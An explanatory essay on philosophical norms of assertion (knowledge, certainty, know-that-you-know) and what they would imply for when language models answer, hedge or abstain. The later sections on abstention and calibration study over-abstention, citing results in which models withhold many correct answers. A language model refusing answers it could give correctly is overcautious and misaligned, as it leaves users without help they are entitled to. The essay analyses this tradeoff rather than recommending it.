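# Certainty and know-that-you-know norms of assertion, and the risk that language models would abstain too often

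## Norms of assertion and what it means for a model to abstain

A norm of assertion is a rule about the epistemic position a speaker must be in to assert something, such as knowing it or having good enough evidence for it. To assert something is to tell someone that it is so, normally with a plain declarative sentence such as "The meeting is at three". Philosophers developed these rules for human speakers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also answer questions in plain declarative sentences, some of them false, and a few researchers have started to borrow the philosophers' rules to try to reduce false answers.

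The best-known rule is the knowledge norm, which comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson's *Knowing and asserting* (1996). Williamson looked for the rules that make assertion what it is, much as the rules of chess make chess what it is. His later wording of the norm is "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p", where p stands for any claim. Since nobody can know a falsehood, the norm forbids every false assertion, and it also forbids lucky guesses. Williamson compares a speaker who asserts without knowing to a person who gives orders without the authority to give them.

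The evidence for the knowledge norm comes mostly from how people talk. In the 1940s G. E. Moore noticed that some sentences sound absurd although they could easily be true. One of his examples, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, is "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do". The sentence isn't a contradiction, since dogs could bark without the speaker knowing it. The knowledge norm explains why it sounds absurd. Whoever asserts that dogs bark presents themselves as knowing it, and this speaker then denies knowing it. The philosopher Matthew Benton notes in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* that the oddity disappears when the same words follow "if" ("If it is raining but I do not know it, I will get soaked"), so it must come from the act of asserting. Weaker rules have a harder time explaining the oddity, because a person can have good reason to believe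 both that it is raining and that they don't know it, and yet "It is raining but I don't know that it is" still sounds wrong.

People also ask "How do you know?" when a speaker has said only that it is raining, without mentioning knowledge. The speaker cannot dismiss the question by replying that they never claimed to know. "Do you know that?" is a sharper challenge, and "You don't know that!" rejects the assertion outright. Similarly, a person who has no idea whether the meeting is at three will say "I don't know" when asked. This is strictly a remark about themselves, not about the meeting, yet everyone accepts it as a reason for not answering.

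The third and weakest piece of evidence comes from lotteries. Any single ticket in a large lottery is overwhelmingly likely to lose, but many people feel that nobody should flatly say "Your ticket will lose" before the draw. Defenders of the knowledge norm explain this by saying that nobody knows it will lose. If they are right, high probability alone is not enough for a flat assertion. But some people don't share the feeling, and Benton points out that they include at least one defender of the norm, so he gives the lottery cases less weight than the other evidence.

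A speaker can break the knowledge norm through no fault of their own. Someone who reads a departure time off a misprinted timetable and passes it on has asserted something false, and so something they did not know. Williamson calls such an assertion impermissible but reasonable. Speakers can only use their own judgement to tell what they know, so in practice, as Benton explains, they follow the norm by keeping quiet whenever they judge that they don't know. The norm's effect on what a speaker says therefore depends on how good that judgement is. For most adults on everyday matters, it is good enough that the difference between knowing something and judging that one knows it is seldom noticeable, but in language models the difference is very noticeable.

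### Asking for more than knowledge

Many critics find the knowledge norm too demanding and would require only truth or reasonable belief, but others want a stricter norm. A certainty norm, such as the one Jason Stanley proposed in 2008, allows speakers to assert only what is certain. A know-that-you-know norm allows them to assert only what they know that they know. Suppose a stranger at a bus stop asks Ana and Ben when the last bus leaves. Both have excellent memories and know from the timetable that it leaves at 11:40. Ana has no doubt, but she has never considered how reliable her memory for timetables is. Ben has checked his memory against the timetable many times and knows that he can rely on it, but he keeps a slight doubt about everything. Under the knowledge norm, both may say "11:40". Under a norm of subjective certainty, only Ana may say it, and under the know-that-you-know norm,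 only Ben may.

These verdicts assume that Ben can know something without being certain of it, and that Ana's good memory gives her knowledge even though she has never examined it. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The verdicts also depend on the kind of certainty. Vollet's *Certainty and Assertion* distinguishes subjective certainty, which is the highest degree of confidence, from epistemic certainty, which requires that the speaker know p, or be in a position to know it, on evidence that gives the highest degree of justification. Ana has subjective certainty, but her memory of a timetable probably doesn't give her epistemic certainty, in which case a norm of epistemic certainty would require her to abstain as well.

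The know-that-you-know norm is stricter than the knowledge norm only if the KK principle, the thesis that whoever knows p also knows that they know p, is false. If the principle is true and Ana knows when the bus leaves, she also knows that she knows, so she meets both norms. A more cautious version holds only that whoever knows p is in a position to know that they know it, perhaps after some reflection. Jaakko Hintikka argued for the principle in 1962 and later clarified that he meant a very strong concept of knowledge, which requires evidence so good that no further inquiry could give a reason to stop believing.

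Ordinary knowledge may require less. On one family of theories, a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* notes that a person who knows nothing about the process may then have no way of finding out that the belief is knowledge. Ana is in that position. Williamson also rejects the principle, arguing that people can gain or lose knowledge gradually and cannot always tell whether they have it.

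### Answers, hedges and abstentions

People say that a language model "knows" a fact when it reliably produces the right answer. This working sense of "knows" leaves open whether the model believes anything.

A model asked what year a minor novel came out can respond in roughly three ways. It can answer flatly, as in "1953". It can hedge by marking the answer as less than fully backed, as in "I think it was 1953" or "probably 1953". Or it can abstain, which means declining to give an answer because of doubt about its truth.

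A speaker who hedges does not claim to meet a strict norm of assertion. "Perhaps Amia went home early, but I don't know that she did" is acceptable, while the same sentence without "perhaps" is an example of Moore's absurdity. So a model under a strict norm could give the same information with a hedge instead of abstaining. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) build their proposal in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* on this possibility. They reserve the word "hallucination" for false answers given without any sign of doubt, and treat a hedged mistake as a hypothesis that the user can weigh. They add that a model that hedges every answer alike doesn't help users judge which answers to trust.

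Studies differ on where hedging ends and abstaining begins. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions they should not answer directly. It uses a second language model to grade each reply, with instructions to count "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses the word more broadly, to cover refusals of harmful requests as well as expressions of uncertainty. It uses the term "partial abstention" for cases where a model says it can't answer and then offers a guess. An abstention rate from one study may therefore include replies that another study would count as hedged answers.

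Refusals of harmful requests are a separate case, because they don't depend on the model's doubt. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates three grounds for withholding a response. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, since more than one film has that title, and a model that knows every date still can't tell which one the user wants. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" asks about a book that doesn't exist. The third prompt requests a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, which the model may know exactly how to do but declines to explain because helping could do harm. Norms of assertion don't cover this refusal, because they concern whether the speaker is in a position to state something, and a model can be in that position even when the information is dangerous.

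Declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety look much the same in a model's output. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, examined the internal activity of six fairly small models to see whether the mechanism differs. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked for something the model could not know, one asked for something it should not provide, and the other two were answerable versions of these. They then compared activity on the declined prompts with activity on the answerable ones. The shift towards declining had much the same direction in both cases, with a peak similarity between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means identical. Signals that distinguished lack of knowledge from safety concerns emerged mainly in the later layers. Anyone measuring abstention has to ask why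 the model declined, since a count of refusals mixes the two kinds.

Abstaining out of doubt does not always lose the user a right answer, because some questions, such as who wrote an invented novel, have none. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests only questions that do have answers. It also cites Williamson's norm as a reason to see abstention as an obligation not to mislead people, as well as a way to avoid risk. In its tests a model first answers or abstains, and if it abstains it must then give its best guess. A wrong guess means that abstaining spared the user an error, while a right one means that the model over-abstained, because it would have answered correctly. This definition is narrower than the over-abstention rate that Itai and colleagues use, which counts every answerable question on which a model abstains, including the ones it would have got wrong.

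Abstaining when uncertain can prevent many errors, but it can also withhold many correct answers. Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a set of questions about little-known facts and told it to reply "I don't know" when it was uncertain. It answered only 29 percent of them, withholding 88 percent of the answers it would have got wrong and 53 percent of those it would have got right. With the same instruction, the older and smaller Llama-3-8B made hardly any mistakes in its first replies because it answered only 0.2 percent of the questions.

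Abstaining too rarely is also a problem, because it can lead to many more false answers. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) sorts replies into right answers, errors and abstentions, and compares two of the company's 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1 percent of the questions and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. A ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. The models also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of abstention alone.

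### Calibration and discrimination

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers usually get this signal by asking the model for its confidence as a percentage, or by computing it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. They judge the signal on two qualities that are easy to confuse.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated model gives answers 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues show that a model can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all. For example, a model that gives every answer 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence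 doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it is given 100 questions and answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, any threshold below 60 percent makes it answer all of them, including the 40 it gets wrong, while a threshold of 60 percent or higher makes it answer none, including the 60 it would get right.

Poor calibration is less of a problem if a model discriminates well between its right and wrong answers. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a cut-off between the two figures would remove all of its errors and keep all of its right answers. A norm of assertion applies to each statement separately, so following one depends on discrimination.

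The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the model had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The model that always reports 60% confidence produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance. The model with the 99s and 98s scores 1.0 because its confidence levels perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

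Yona and colleagues collected published results on realistic factual questions and found that most AUROC values fell between 0.70 and 0.85. These values are well above chance but too low to remove most errors without discarding many correct answers. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25 percent error rate, cutting errors to 5 percent required discarding 52 percent of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still required discarding about 28 percent.

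A target of 5 percent is lenient compared with the philosophers' norms, since even the plain knowledge norm forbids every false assertion. The stricter norms, which require certainty or knowing that one knows, would also have a model withhold some true answers that it knows. Under a stricter norm, a model that cannot reliably tell what it knows might hedge or abstain on nearly everything. Or it might misjudge its own knowledge and keep stating falsehoods without hedging, while withholding many correct answers.

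## The case for requiring certainty

The case for a certainty norm grew out of Peter Unger's argument in *Ignorance* (1975) that people know hardly anything. Unger argued that whoever knows something is certain of it, and that hardly anyone is ever certain of anything. Gerken and Petersen, in *Epistemic norms of assertion and action*, also trace the knowledge norm back to Unger, two decades before Williamson's paper. If people may assert only what they know, and they know hardly anything, then nearly everything they assert breaks that norm.

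Unger supported the first premise with sentences such as "He really knew that it was raining, but he wasn't absolutely certain", which sounds inconsistent. For the second, he compared "certain" with "flat". A pavement seems flat until someone compares it with a smooth desk, which is flatter, so Unger concluded that the pavement isn't really flat. Likewise, if I am more certain that I exist than that a meeting starts at three, I am not really certain about the meeting. Beddor notes in *Certainty in Action* that perhaps only logical truths and "I think, therefore I am" would count as certain by this standard.

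In *Knowledge and Certainty*, Stanley (2008) agrees that Unger's sentences sound odd but denies that knowledge requires certainty. He compares certainty with truth, which knowledge clearly requires. "Everything anyone knows is true" sounds trivial, but "Everyone is certain of everything she knows" does not. "I know that Bill came to the party. In fact, he did" sounds repetitive, because the first sentence already implies the second. Continuing instead with "In fact, I'm certain that he did" seems to add something.

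The oddity also depends on whether the speaker is talking about themselves. "I know the shop is open, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds wrong, while "Maria knows the shop is open but, being cautious, she isn't certain of it" sounds fine. If knowledge required certainty, both should sound wrong, just as "I know the shop is open, but it's closed" and "Maria knows the shop is open, but it's closed" both do.

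Stanley takes another example from Unger's own book. An examiner asks a student when the Battle of Hastings took place. The student fumbles, then says without confidence that it was in 1066. If the student remembers the date from their reading, the examiner will naturally conclude that they knew the answer, although they plainly weren't certain.

Unger replied that the examiner is speaking loosely, and that stressing a word brings out its literal meaning. "He actually *knows* it's a Cadillac, but he's not absolutely certain" does sound contradictory. Stanley answers that stress can change what a sentence means. "Bill only introduced *John* to Frank" means that Bill introduced nobody else to Frank, while "Bill only introduced John to *Frank*" means that he introduced John to nobody else. People also say "I just *knew* you had cheated me" after finding out that they were wrong, and nobody concludes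 from this that people can know falsehoods. Stanley admits that he cannot explain why stressing "know" has the effect Unger noticed. The cases of the student and cautious Maria are still good evidence that people can know things without the highest degree of confidence in them.

### Stanley's two norms

If knowledge doesn't require certainty, the knowledge norm doesn't explain why "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" sounds as absurd as Moore's sentence with "know". On Stanley's view, a speaker could know that dogs bark without being certain of it, so the norm gives them no reason not to admit their uncertainty.

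Stanley makes certainty a condition of asserting instead of knowing. "Dogs bark, but it's not certain that they do" is odd too, and here the speaker is talking about the evidence, not their own confidence. He therefore proposes two norms: assert that p only if you are subjectively certain that p, and assert that p only if you are epistemically certain that p. Someone who asserts that dogs bark presents themselves as certain in both senses, and adding "I'm not certain" or "it's not certain" takes this back.

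The norms also explain Moore's original examples. Someone who is subjectively certain that dogs bark believes that they do, so they cannot sensibly add "but I don't believe it". Adding "but I don't know it" takes one more step to explain, because a person can have conclusive evidence for something they have never thought about. Until a moment ago, you probably had no belief about whether there was an elephant in your bedroom, so you didn't know there wasn't one. But you were in a position to know it, and you did know it as soon as you considered the question. Speakers have normally considered what they assert, so if it is epistemically certain for them, they know it.

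Unger's sentences are then weaker evidence that knowledge requires certainty. To assert "I know the shop is open", a speaker must be certain that they know it. Since nobody can know a falsehood, they must also be certain that the shop is open, and "but I'm not certain" contradicts this. A speaker who describes cautious Maria says nothing about their own certainty, so there is no conflict.

"Are you sure?" is as natural a response to an assertion as "How do you know?" Stanley argues that the knowledge norm directly explains only the second question, while a certainty norm explains both, because a person who is certain of something is also in a position to know it. Gerken and Petersen report that several critics instead conclude that if people can challenge an assertion with either question, these challenges may not show which norm is correct.

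Stanley suspects that one of his norms may derive from the other. If subjective certainty is basic, a further rule could require people to be subjectively certain only of what is epistemically certain. But a rule about an attitude doesn't automatically apply to statements about that attitude. For example, many philosophers think people should believe only what they know, yet it is acceptable to say "I believe that dogs bark, but I don't know it." If epistemic certainty is basic, the derivation is simpler. People can't directly control how good their evidence is, but they can check their own confidence, so a careful speaker who wants to assert only what is epistemically certain will assert only what they are subjectively certain of. Stanley adopts this second view for the sake of discussion.

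He adds an argument from testimony. People who learn something from a speaker usually have weaker grounds for it than the speaker does. If the speaker only just knew it, the listener would end up with slightly less than knowledge, yet people regularly gain knowledge by listening to others. A certainty norm would explain this by requiring speakers to have better grounds than knowledge needs. An awkward consequence is that the listener may gain knowledge without certainty, and would then have to hedge when passing the information on.

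### Williamson's explanation and Turri's objection

Defenders of the knowledge norm have tried to explain the same sentences without a second norm. Williamson suggests that people are reluctant to let the standards for knowledge and certainty differ. When a speaker says that dogs bark and adds that they aren't certain of it, listeners take the first part to express knowledge and expect the speaker to be certain too. Williamson thinks knowledge is still enough for assertion when people use "certain" for something much more demanding than knowledge.

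Turri, in *Prompting Challenges*, objects that people who ask "Are you certain?" usually have ordinary standards in mind, not the highest possible ones. Those standards might still be higher than the standards for knowledge, and if they are, Williamson has not explained why the question is appropriate. Vollet adds that Williamson gives no reason for the supposed reluctance, and that people don't seem to feel it when they talk about someone like Maria.

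Turri defends the knowledge norm in another way, by suggesting that being certain is roughly the same as knowing that you know. On this view, someone who asks "Are you certain?" is asking whether the speaker knows that they have met the norm. But Vollet points out that this weakens one of the main arguments for the knowledge norm. If people can challenge an assertion by asking for more than the norm requires, they might also be doing so when they ask "How do you know?", and assertion might require only truth.

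The way people ask for information also provides evidence. "Do you know what time it is?" is a normal way to ask for the time, while "Are you certain what time it is?" is not. Turri takes this as a sign that assertion is more closely tied to knowledge than to certainty. Vollet replies that "I'm not sure" is as good a way to decline a question as "I don't know". That is true, but it doesn't explain why only the first question works as a request.

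In *Knowledge, Certainty and Assertion*, Turri tested the knowledge and certainty norms on 182 people in the United States. In one story, Angelo is in a forest cabin during deer-hunting season and hears two loud bangs. His daughter asks whether somebody is hunting nearby. Some participants judged whether Angelo knows that someone is hunting and whether he should say so. Others answered the same questions with "is certain" in place of "knows". Judgements about what he should say differed from judgements about certainty in 49 percent of cases, and from judgements about knowledge in 18 percent. In a second story, about a manager who consults an accurate but imperfect staff list, the figures were 26 percent for certainty and 8 percent for knowledge.

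The most troubling result for a certainty norm is that 45 percent of the people asked about Angelo's certainty thought that he wasn't certain but should tell his daughter that someone was hunting. However, the experiment didn't separate flat answers from hedged ones, so some participants may have imagined him saying "probably". It also asked whether Angelo "is certain", which concerns his confidence, so the result is weaker evidence about epistemic certainty. Turri himself would not be surprised to find an everyday kind of certainty that is equivalent to knowledge, in which case the certainty and knowledge norms may not conflict.

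### Letting the context set the standard

Stanley and later defenders of certainty norms hold that the standard for "certain" varies with the context, much as the standard for "tall" does. Vollet gives the example of a passenger whose plane has just landed. When a friend phones to ask whether he might still be in the air, the passenger replies that it's certain he is on the ground, because he can see through the window that he is. A student in a class on Descartes may look at a table just as clearly and deny that it's certain the table is there, because an evil demon might be deceiving everyone. Both can be right, because the class uses a higher standard.

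Vollet argues that "know" doesn't vary in this way. Suppose John says it's certain that Robert will arrive at ten, and then admits that he can't rule out an exceptional traffic jam. He can reasonably explain that he didn't mean it was *that* certain. If he had said that he knew Robert would arrive at ten, it would be strange for him to explain that he didn't mean knowledge in that sense.

The grounds people need for an assertion seem to vary with context. Hearsay is often good enough in conversation, but a witness in court should have first-hand knowledge. Yet "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong in any setting. Vollet can explain both facts by holding that the standard for certainty varies with context but never falls below what knowledge requires. A knowledge norm with a fixed standard for knowledge offers no simple explanation of why a witness in court needs stronger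 grounds.

Vollet also gives a reason to treat epistemic certainty, rather than subjective certainty, as the basic requirement. Suppose John reads a book by his favourite guru and becomes certain that he is a cabbage. If subjective certainty were enough, John could properly assert that he is a cabbage. Worse, someone who lacked the right to assert something could gain it just by becoming more convinced.

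In 2019, the philosopher Esben Nedenskov Petersen published a version that keeps the knowledge norm and adds a certainty norm. Speakers must know what they assert, and their belief must also rest on evidence that makes it certain by the standards of the context. Unlike Stanley, Petersen doesn't require subjective certainty. Ben, who has a well-tested memory but slight doubts, would break Stanley's subjective norm and could still satisfy both of Petersen's norms.

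Beddor argues that, in deciding what to do, people may take something for granted only if it is epistemically certain for them. A shopper who reasons "The store is open, so I'll go" takes it for granted that the store is open, while one who reasons "It's 99.99 percent likely that the store is open" relies only on a probability. Beddor applies the same standard to assertion.

One of Beddor's cases, taken from the philosopher Baron Reed, is a quiz on Roman history. Hugo gets a jellybean for each right answer, a painful shock for each wrong one, and nothing if he stays silent. He knows that Caesar was born in 100 BC, but not with absolute certainty. Beddor thinks Hugo should keep quiet, because the threat of a shock raises the standard for certainty. A defender of the knowledge norm could reply that Hugo knows the date well enough to assert it but has a practical reason not to. Gerken and Petersen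 note that an assertion can meet the epistemic requirement and still fail to meet others.

In another case the stakes are tiny. A survey offers a keychain to anyone who gets at least half of its questions right, and one question asks you to pick a true statement from a pair. The first is that Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy*. The second is that either 1=1 or Boethius wrote it. You know both are true, but it seems you should choose the second, because it can't possibly be false. Beddor explains that comparing the two raises the standard for certainty, so the first no longer meets it. His explanation fits the case well, but a choice between two answers is unusual, and someone who is just asked who wrote the book has no safer answer to compare.

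### Is certainty too much to ask?

The main objection to all these norms is that people assert things all the time without being certain of them. Duncan Pritchard raised it in 2008. Others go further and hold that assertion requires only belief. In one of Pritchard's examples, Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar town and asks the first person she meets for directions, and that person, who knows the area, tells her the way. Pritchard thinks she now knows the way and could tell someone else, but that nobody would call her certain. If he is right, a certainty norm wrongly forbids her to repeat the directions without hedging.

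Vollet first replies that Jenny may well be certain by the standards of the situation. She acts on the directions without hesitating, and if she had asked the local whether they were certain, the local could have said yes and mentioned having lived there for ten years. If Jenny has real doubts, Vollet thinks she ought to say something like "I was told that this is the right direction". This is plausible, but it is less clear that a confident Jenny meets a norm of *epistemic* certainty, since setting off promptly shows confidence rather than good evidence. Stanley's argument from testimony makes her case harder, because it implies that her grounds are weaker than the local's. This is less of a problem for Vollet, because he thinks being in a position to know something is often enough for certainty.

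Vollet also suggests that a doubtful Jenny could be speaking loosely, and mean only that this is the right direction if what she heard is true. But if an unspoken condition makes Jenny's assertion acceptable, it could do the same for almost any overconfident statement, and the norm would then rule out very little.

In Pritchard's other example, he is walking confidently towards his car when his wife asks whether he is certain it's parked there, and whether he could be wrong. Pritchard thinks he would be unlikely to say that he is certain. Vollet disagrees, saying that "Yes, I'm fairly certain" would be a natural answer that stands by the original claim. This is hard to reconcile with one of Stanley's examples of knowledge without certainty, "There are some things I know, of which I'm only fairly certain", where "fairly certain" has to mean less than certain. The word "only" or the context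 may explain the difference. But if "fairly certain" can mean either certain or not certain, it is difficult to say when a speaker has broken the norm.

Petersen also holds that how much evidence certainty requires depends on the context. He adds that people usually have much better evidence for what they know than knowledge requires, so what they know will usually be certain as well. This would explain why a strict norm could go unnoticed in everyday conversation. The certainty norm and the knowledge norm would then usually permit the same assertions, and would differ mainly when a speaker has barely enough evidence to know something, as Jenny perhaps does.

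### Three readings of "certain"

How strict a certainty norm is depends on what "certain" means. When Ana replies to the stranger at the bus stop, for example, she might remember the time, 11:40, from reading the timetable yesterday.

On the strictest reading, "certain" means having a probability of 1. If this probability measures Ana's confidence, she must be willing to bet on 11:40 at any odds. She may feel no doubt, but she would probably refuse to stake her house against a penny. If it measures her evidence, that evidence must leave no chance of error, and her memory of a timetable doesn't exclude a misprint. Either way she would have to hedge or say nothing, and so would a language model whose confidence never quite reached 1. Stanley agrees that such a norm would be impossibly demanding.

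Williamson's view of evidence is one important exception, because on it the certainty norm requires nothing beyond knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* explains that on this view, a person's evidence consists of everything they know. If Ana knows that the bus leaves at 11:40, this fact is part of her evidence and so has a probability of 1, which means she may answer.

A threshold of 1 also has drawbacks for groups investigating a question together. Olsson and Vallinder (2013), in *Norms of assertion and communication in social networks*, simulated a community whose members investigate a claim and share their conclusions, to find the threshold that would most help the community reach the truth. Requiring certainty was best only in the limit of inquiry and communication, and a lower threshold worked better in less idealised cases.

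On a second reading, "certain" means the top of a scale whose fineness depends on the context. The philosopher David Lewis answered Unger's argument about the pavement this way. The pavement's bumps are too small to matter to someone walking on it, so it counts as flat until someone applies a finer standard by comparing it with the desk. If the stranger is only curious, the difference between remembering the timetable and having it in front of her is too small to matter, and Ana may say "11:40". If missing the bus would mean missing an operation, the difference might matter, and she should check or hedge. Stanley himself thinks "certain" requires a high enough point on the scale, not necessarily the top, but whether Ana may answer would still depend on the context.

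On the third reading, which is Beddor's own proposal, something is certain if it holds in every contextually relevant possibility that the speaker's evidence leaves open. Ana's memory rules out 11:10 and midnight, and normally nobody needs to consider misprints or evil demons, so she may answer that the bus leaves at 11:40. But mentioning a possibility tends to make it relevant. If the stranger asks whether the timetable changed this morning, Ana can't rule that out, so she may no longer give that answer flatly. She may still say that the bus was due to leave at 11:40 according to yesterday's timetable.

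## The case for requiring that speakers know that they know

Turri suggests that being certain is roughly the same as knowing that you know. This connects the certainty norm to the other norm that requires more than knowledge from speakers, the know-that-you-know norm. Philosophers have argued for this norm from how some sentences sound, from a general principle about permission, and from what speakers convey without stating it. If any of these arguments works, it seems to also support a norm that requires every further level of knowledge.

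### Dubious assertions

The knowledge norm explains why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd. Nobody can know the whole sentence, because they would have to know that it's raining and also know that they don't know this. In *Dubious assertions*, Sosa (2008) objects that the explanation doesn't extend to similar sentences, such as "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is." Philosophers now call sentences of this form dubious assertions.

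In *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, San illustrates the oddity with a short conversation. Someone reports that it's raining, and a listener tells a third person that the speaker knows it's raining. The speaker protests that they never said they knew it and don't know whether they do. The confused listener asks whether it's raining, and the speaker replies that it is.

The argument for a stricter norm then goes as follows:

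1. "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is" sounds wrong in much the same way as Moore's sentence.
2. A norm of assertion that explains Moore's sentence should therefore explain this one too.
3. The plain knowledge norm doesn't explain it, unless the KK principle is true. A person could know that it's raining without knowing that they know it, and could be aware of this. They would then know both halves of the sentence, so the norm would let them assert it.
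4. The know-that-you-know norm does explain it. To assert the first half, speakers must know that they know it's raining, and in the second half they deny that they do.

The same problem returns one level up. "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that I know that it is" sounds no better, and the know-that-you-know norm doesn't rule it out. Someone could know that they know it's raining, lack the next level of knowledge, and know that they know they lack it. A norm with three levels would forbid this sentence but permit a longer one of the same kind.

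Simon Goldstein concludes in *Iterated Knowledge* that speakers may assert only what they omega know, which means knowing it, knowing that they know it, and so on through every level. This one norm rules out all the sentences, because a speaker who omega knew any of them would also omega know that it's raining, and then couldn't truthfully deny any level of that knowledge. Sosa instead treated dubious assertions as a weakness in the case for the knowledge norm.

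Goldstein's conclusion depends on the longer sentences being wrong, not just hard to follow. Benton, in *Dubious Objections from Iterated Conjunctions*, thinks even the short ones only "clunk", whereas Moore's sentence "clashes". Goldstein replies that "It's raining, but Mary doesn't know whether John knows whether Mary knows that it's raining" is just as complicated but sounds acceptable.

He also spreads a dubious assertion over a conversation, so that each remark is short and easy to understand. A speaker says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. When a listener asks how they know that they know this, the speaker replies that they never said they did. They may or may not know that they know it, but the question was only when she died. The speaker still seems to have undermined the original answer. This is good evidence that it matters whether speakers know that they know, but weaker evidence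 about the tenth level, where most people wouldn't understand the question.

### Permission and knowledge

Goldstein's other argument doesn't depend on how sentences sound. Suppose you have drunk two beers and don't know whether you are sober. Even if you are in fact sober, he thinks you may not drive home, because it would be too risky. He generalises this into a principle called Norm Iteration: if you may do something only if p, then you may do it only if you know p. Applying the principle repeatedly gives the following argument:

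1. You may drive home only if you are sober.
2. By Norm Iteration, you may drive home only if you know that you are sober.
3. This is a new condition on driving home, so Norm Iteration applies to it too. You may drive home only if you know that you know that you are sober.
4. Each new condition produces another in the same way, so you may drive home only if you omega know that you are sober.

The same reasoning applies to assertion, and it can start from the modest rule that people may assert only what is true. Applying Norm Iteration once gives the knowledge norm, applying it twice gives the know-that-you-know norm, and repeating it indefinitely gives the omega norm. Critics who think truth is enough for assertion would therefore end up with a far stricter norm than the one they rejected. Stopping at two levels looks arbitrary, since the reason for adding the second seems to justify a third.

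One way to stop the regress is to say that each further requirement is weaker than the last. Driving home drunk is very bad, driving home sober without knowing that you are sober is less bad, and at some level there is nothing left to object to. Goldstein replies that dubious assertions would then sound less odd as they get longer, and he doesn't think they do. Another response is to start from a different rule, that people may assert whatever they justifiably believe. Norm Iteration then requires them to omega know a fact about their own minds, that their belief is justified, but not that it is raining.

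Norm Iteration also gives strange results in some cases. Suppose a funder should support a research project only if its hypothesis is true and the funder doesn't know whether it is. Norm Iteration would require the funder to know that both conditions hold, which is impossible, so the funder could never support any project. Goldstein considers exempting conditions that nobody can know to hold, but this might also permit asserting Moore's sentence, and the principle should explain why that is wrong. He doesn't settle on a solution.

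The drink-driving example makes the first application of the principle persuasive, but it supports the others less. A driver might know from a reliable breathalyser that they are sober, but never have wondered how reliable it is. They may not know that they know, yet it is hard to see what they do wrong by driving home.

### What speakers convey without stating it

A conversational implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating. When Ann suggests trying a wine and Bob replies "I don't drink cheap wine", he implicates that this wine is cheap. Haziza (2021), in *Assertion, Implicature, and Iterated Knowledge*, argues that people may implicate only what they know. Ann can fairly ask how Bob knows that the wine is cheap, even though he never said it was. If he admits that he doesn't know, he takes back what he implied. Likewise, telling a lottery ticket holder "Sorry, better luck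 next time" without knowing the result seems as bad as saying outright that the ticket lost.

Haziza combines this norm with the knowledge norm of assertion:

1. A speaker who asserts p implicates that they know p, because listeners assume that speakers follow the knowledge norm.
2. A speaker may assert something only if they may implicate everything that they implicate by asserting it.
3. A speaker may implicate only what they know.
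4. So a speaker may assert p only if they know that they know p.

If this conclusion is right, listeners can assume that speakers follow the know-that-you-know norm. A speaker who asserts p then implicates that they know that they know p, and must know this as well. This adds a third level of knowledge, and the same argument can be repeated.

The premise that speakers implicate their own knowledge is open to doubt, because people can usually cancel an implicature. "I ate some of the pizza" suggests that the speaker didn't eat all of it, but they can add "I ate all of it." Nobody can cancel the suggestion of knowledge by saying "Carlos is in his office, but I don't know that." Haziza replies that only a change of context can cancel some implicatures. If Ann says that Dan is honest and Bob answers "And I'm the Queen of England", he implicates that he disagrees, and he can't sensibly add that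 he agrees with her. But if the actual Queen introduces herself with those words, she doesn't express disagreement with anyone. Similarly, a tired teacher who claims to have graded a million exams doesn't implicate knowing that there were a million.

This makes the premise defensible at the first level. At later levels, listeners would have to work out increasingly complicated norms, and Haziza grants for the sake of argument that ordinary speakers can't do this indefinitely.

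Haziza (2022), in *Assertion and the "How do you know?" challenge*, reaches the same conclusion from a question that defenders of the knowledge norm often cite:

1. A speaker may assert p only if they can give an acceptable answer to "How do you know?"
2. To be acceptable, the answer must itself be something the speaker may say. For example, "His lottery ticket lost" is not a good answer from someone who knows only the odds.
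3. In answering, the speaker either asserts that they know p or takes it for granted. "He told me, but I don't know that he won the race" is no defence of the claim that he won.
4. Whatever a speaker may take for granted in this way, they may also assert.
5. So a speaker may assert p only if they may assert that they know p.

If people may assert only what they may claim to know, then a speaker may assert p only if they may also assert that they know p. Under the knowledge norm, this requires them to know that they know p. The same reasoning applies to the assertion that they know p, which adds another level, and so on. Keith DeRose, who defends the knowledge norm, denies that people may assert only what they may claim to know, but admits that clear counterexamples are hard to find.

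Ana may know when the last bus leaves without knowing that she knows it, since she has never considered how reliable her memory for timetables is. If the stranger at the bus stop asks how she knows, "I read it on the timetable" seems a perfectly good answer. On Haziza's account, when she gives that answer she takes it for granted that she knows when the bus leaves, and she may do so only if she knows that she knows it. Either her answer is improper, or she knows that she knows, even though she seems not to.

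### If the KK principle is true

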